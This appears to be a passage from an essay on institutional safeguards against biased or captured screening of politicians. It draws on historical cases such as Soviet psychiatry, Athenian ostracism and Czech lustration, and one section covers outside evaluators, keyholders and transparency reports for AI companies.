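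A second expert, hired by the person being assessed, is useful because experts tend to favour the side that hired them, as Murrie and Boccaccini found. If the state's expert scores a politician 1.5 points too high and her own expert scores her 1.5 points too low, the average is right. This fails if both experts learned the same mistaken theory, or if nobody dares to give an opinion in her favour. The latter was a danger in the Soviet Union, where the authorities imprisoned Anatoly Koryagin for giving such opinions.

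Blinding could reduce the bias further. To hide a famous politician's identity, a clerk could split her file into separate incidents, remove names and parties, and mix the incidents with some from other politicians' careers. The assessors would then see Lind's hospital closure next to closures by members of the governing party. If they called only hers ruthless, they would have to point to a difference other than politics. The clerk would need supervision too, because he could leave out everything to Lind's credit, as Boroson did with Goldwater's press cuttings.

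The law should also state how certain the examiners must be. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required at least "clear and convincing" evidence before a state commits someone to a psychiatric hospital. It did not demand proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatrists might never be able to provide it.

Suppose a screening law demands 90% certainty. If 1% of candidates are malevolent, one who fails the hypothetical test of malevolence has only about a 15% chance of being malevolent. To reach 90%, the state would need further evidence about 50 times as likely to turn up for a malevolent person as for a harmless one. If 10% of candidates are malevolent, evidence 4.5 times as likely to turn up for a malevolent person would be enough. Two former employees who call Lind ruthless are much weaker evidence than the 1% case requires, because many decent but demanding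 bosses have left two people resentful.

An appeal protects people only if a court decides it before the harm is done. Kazakh officials moved Vorontsov to a psychiatric institution before a court could consider his appeal, and Lind's court was not going to hear her case until after the election. The AfD did better because the Cologne court provisionally stopped the agency's label almost ten months after the agency announced it, while the main hearing will begin 22 months after the announcement. A screening law could give candidates similar protection by keeping them on the ballot until their last appeal has ended. A malevolent candidate might then win the election before the appeals end, so the law would also need to set short deadlines for the courts.

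### Ostracism and other limited penalties

In the fifth century BC, the Athenians could exile a politician for ten years without finding him guilty of anything. Each year they voted on whether to hold an ostracism. If they agreed, about two months later citizens handed in pieces of broken pottery with a name scratched on them. At least 6,000 people had to take part, although one ancient writer says that a man needed 6,000 votes against him. The man named most often had ten days to leave the city, but he kept his citizenship and property.

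These limits allowed the Athenians to correct a mistake. They ostracised the general Aristides in 482 BC, then recalled him two years later when the Persians invaded, and he commanded Athenian troops the following year. But rivals manipulated the vote. Archaeologists found about 190 pieces of pottery in a well with the name of the statesman Themistocles written on them by only 14 people, so his enemies had probably prepared ballots to hand out. According to Plutarch, Alcibiades and Nicias were both in danger of exile around 416 BC, so they combined their supporters to ostracise a third politician, Hyperbolus. The Athenians never used ostracism again.

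A measure with a milder penalty can be worth having at a higher risk of capture, because it does less harm if captured. If the harm of a captured measure falls from nine times the benefit of an honest one to twice the benefit, the measure is worth having while the risk of capture is below 33%, instead of 10%. But a ten-year penalty may not be mild for a modern politician, since it could last the rest of their career.

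Since 2017, Germany has been able to cut off a party's public funding, a milder penalty than a ban. The Federal Constitutional Court did this to the former NPD for six years in *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024). The party could still stand for election, and it had already lost its claim to funding because of its poor results in 2021. Applicants do not have to show that such a party might succeed, and they can repeatedly request another six years. A penalty that is easy to impose on a harmless party, and to renew, can spread as powers against terrorism did.

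### Expiry dates, reviewers and compensation

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a power, but they may renew it. In 1991 Czechoslovakia barred former secret police officers, their recorded collaborators and senior communist officials from many public posts, a practice called lustration. The law was supposed to last five years, but the Czech parliament extended it in 1995 and made it permanent in 2000, both times over President Václav Havel's veto. If renewal required a two-thirds majority, a government would normally need some opposition votes to keep such a power.

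Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws can see secret material and publishes reports. In 2009 the reviewer, Lord Carlile, criticised the police for overusing their power to search people without suspicion. The police continued until after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain the next year. A reviewer who can only advise needs a court or parliament that will act on the advice.

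Agencies should also look for errors and publish their error rates. Outsiders could re-examine random samples of the people the test flagged and the people it cleared. This would reveal a bad test, but it would not detect falsification if only a few results were falsified.

Compensation gives officials a reason to be careful, especially if their own department pays. But it often comes late. Winterwerp's dispute with the Dutch government ended in a settlement in 1981, 13 years after the mayor committed him. A minister may also consider any sum worth paying to remove a rival before an election, particularly with taxpayers' money. Personal penalties would do more to deter examiners from knowingly certifying falsehoods. Soviet psychiatrists admitted past abuse in a 1989 statement, but named nobody responsible.

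### Outside checks on AI companies

AI companies review their own decisions about dangerous users, but some have promised to let in outside evaluators. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press. Because the president would choose the overseer, that person would be a weak check on political pressure from him.

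Outside evaluators can find faults that a company would rather not publicize, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it tested GPT-6 Astra. But both commitments mainly concern the danger of powerful models, and tests of a model's abilities will not show whether the company bans one party's supporters more readily than another's. To find that out, evaluators would need the classifiers' definitions, random samples of banned and reported users, and a list of government requests. They could also run matched left-wing and right-wing messages through the classifier in use. Customers' privacy would limit what evaluators could see. An evaluator that the company picks and pays is not independent, so a regulator could assign evaluators by lot and guarantee their right to publish.

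Multi-party authorisation means that nobody can take a dangerous step alone. ICANN uses this method to protect the main cryptographic key of the internet's address system. Each of its two sites has seven trusted volunteers from outside the organisation, and at least three of them must be present before anyone can use the key. An AI company could require approval from three of five independent keyholders before it changes its definition of a dangerous user or gives anyone access to a model without safeguards.

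If a faction had an independent 10% chance of controlling each of the five keyholders, it would have about a 0.9% chance of controlling three or more. If one government appointed all five, that chance might be close to 10%. The keyholders would also need technical control of the model, because an engineer who could copy it would not need their approval.

Publishing data is the easiest of these checks to start. Google began to release figures on government requests in 2010, and other technology companies followed. A useful report from an AI company would give the numbers of flags, bans, appeals, reversals and referrals to the police, and the number of referrals that involved a real threat. It would also list government requests by country and legal ground. American law lets companies report secret national-security requests only in broad numerical ranges, which could hide a small campaign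 against an opposition party. The EU's prohibitions on some kinds of scoring do not fill this gap, because a company that bans users for what they type can usually avoid falling under them.

### Matching designs to failures

| Failure | Design that addresses it | Its weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Biased definition | Judge conduct and exclude political belief as evidence | Misses people who have not yet acted, and officials can invent offences |
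| Hired expert | The accused's own expert, assessors chosen by lot, blinding | All the experts may share a bias, and someone has to choose the pool and edit the file |
| False positive | A high burden of proof, an appeal before the penalty, short and reversible penalties | Lets more malevolent people through, and a short penalty can still decide an election |
| Drift | Expiry dates, a two-thirds vote to renew, independent reviewers | Frightened legislators renew, and reviewers may only advise |
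| Capture | Independent courts, supermajorities, several keyholders | One faction may win a supermajority or appoint all the gatekeepers |

Safeguards work best together when they do not depend on the same people. A randomly selected panel, an appeal court and an independent reviewer add little to one another if the same minister controls the list of examiners, appoints the judges and chooses the reviewer.

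### When courts and the press lose their independence

A rule requiring a two-thirds vote in parliament protects the opposition only until one party or alliance wins two-thirds of the seats. In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's alliance won about 53% of the party-list vote and 68% of the seats. The alliance then changed how parliament nominated constitutional judges, expanded the court and passed a new constitution without the opposition's votes.

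Once a government controls the courts, an appeal or a burden of proof offers hardly any protection. The accused may still bring an expert, but the judge can ignore the testimony. A definition based on conduct fails if judges accept invented offences, and the same judges decide on compensation. A captured court could use Germany's procedure for party bans to dissolve the opposition. Expiry dates fail when the ruling party also controls parliament. Published error rates and reports on bans lose most of their value if no newspaper can print them, and officials may falsify them.

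Some safeguards can survive abroad when a government abuses its power at home. American psychiatrists found no mental illness in the dissident Petro Grigorenko after he had left the Soviet Union, and keyholders in several countries could refuse to unlock a system for a new dictator. Foreign judges can rule against a government but cannot make it obey, and Russia continued to persecute Jehovah's Witnesses after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favor.

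Limits on what the state collects last longer than limits on how it may use its files. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials recorded residents' religion in population registers for ordinary administration. After invading in 1940, the Germans used the registers to find Jews. In March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry, but most of the records survived.
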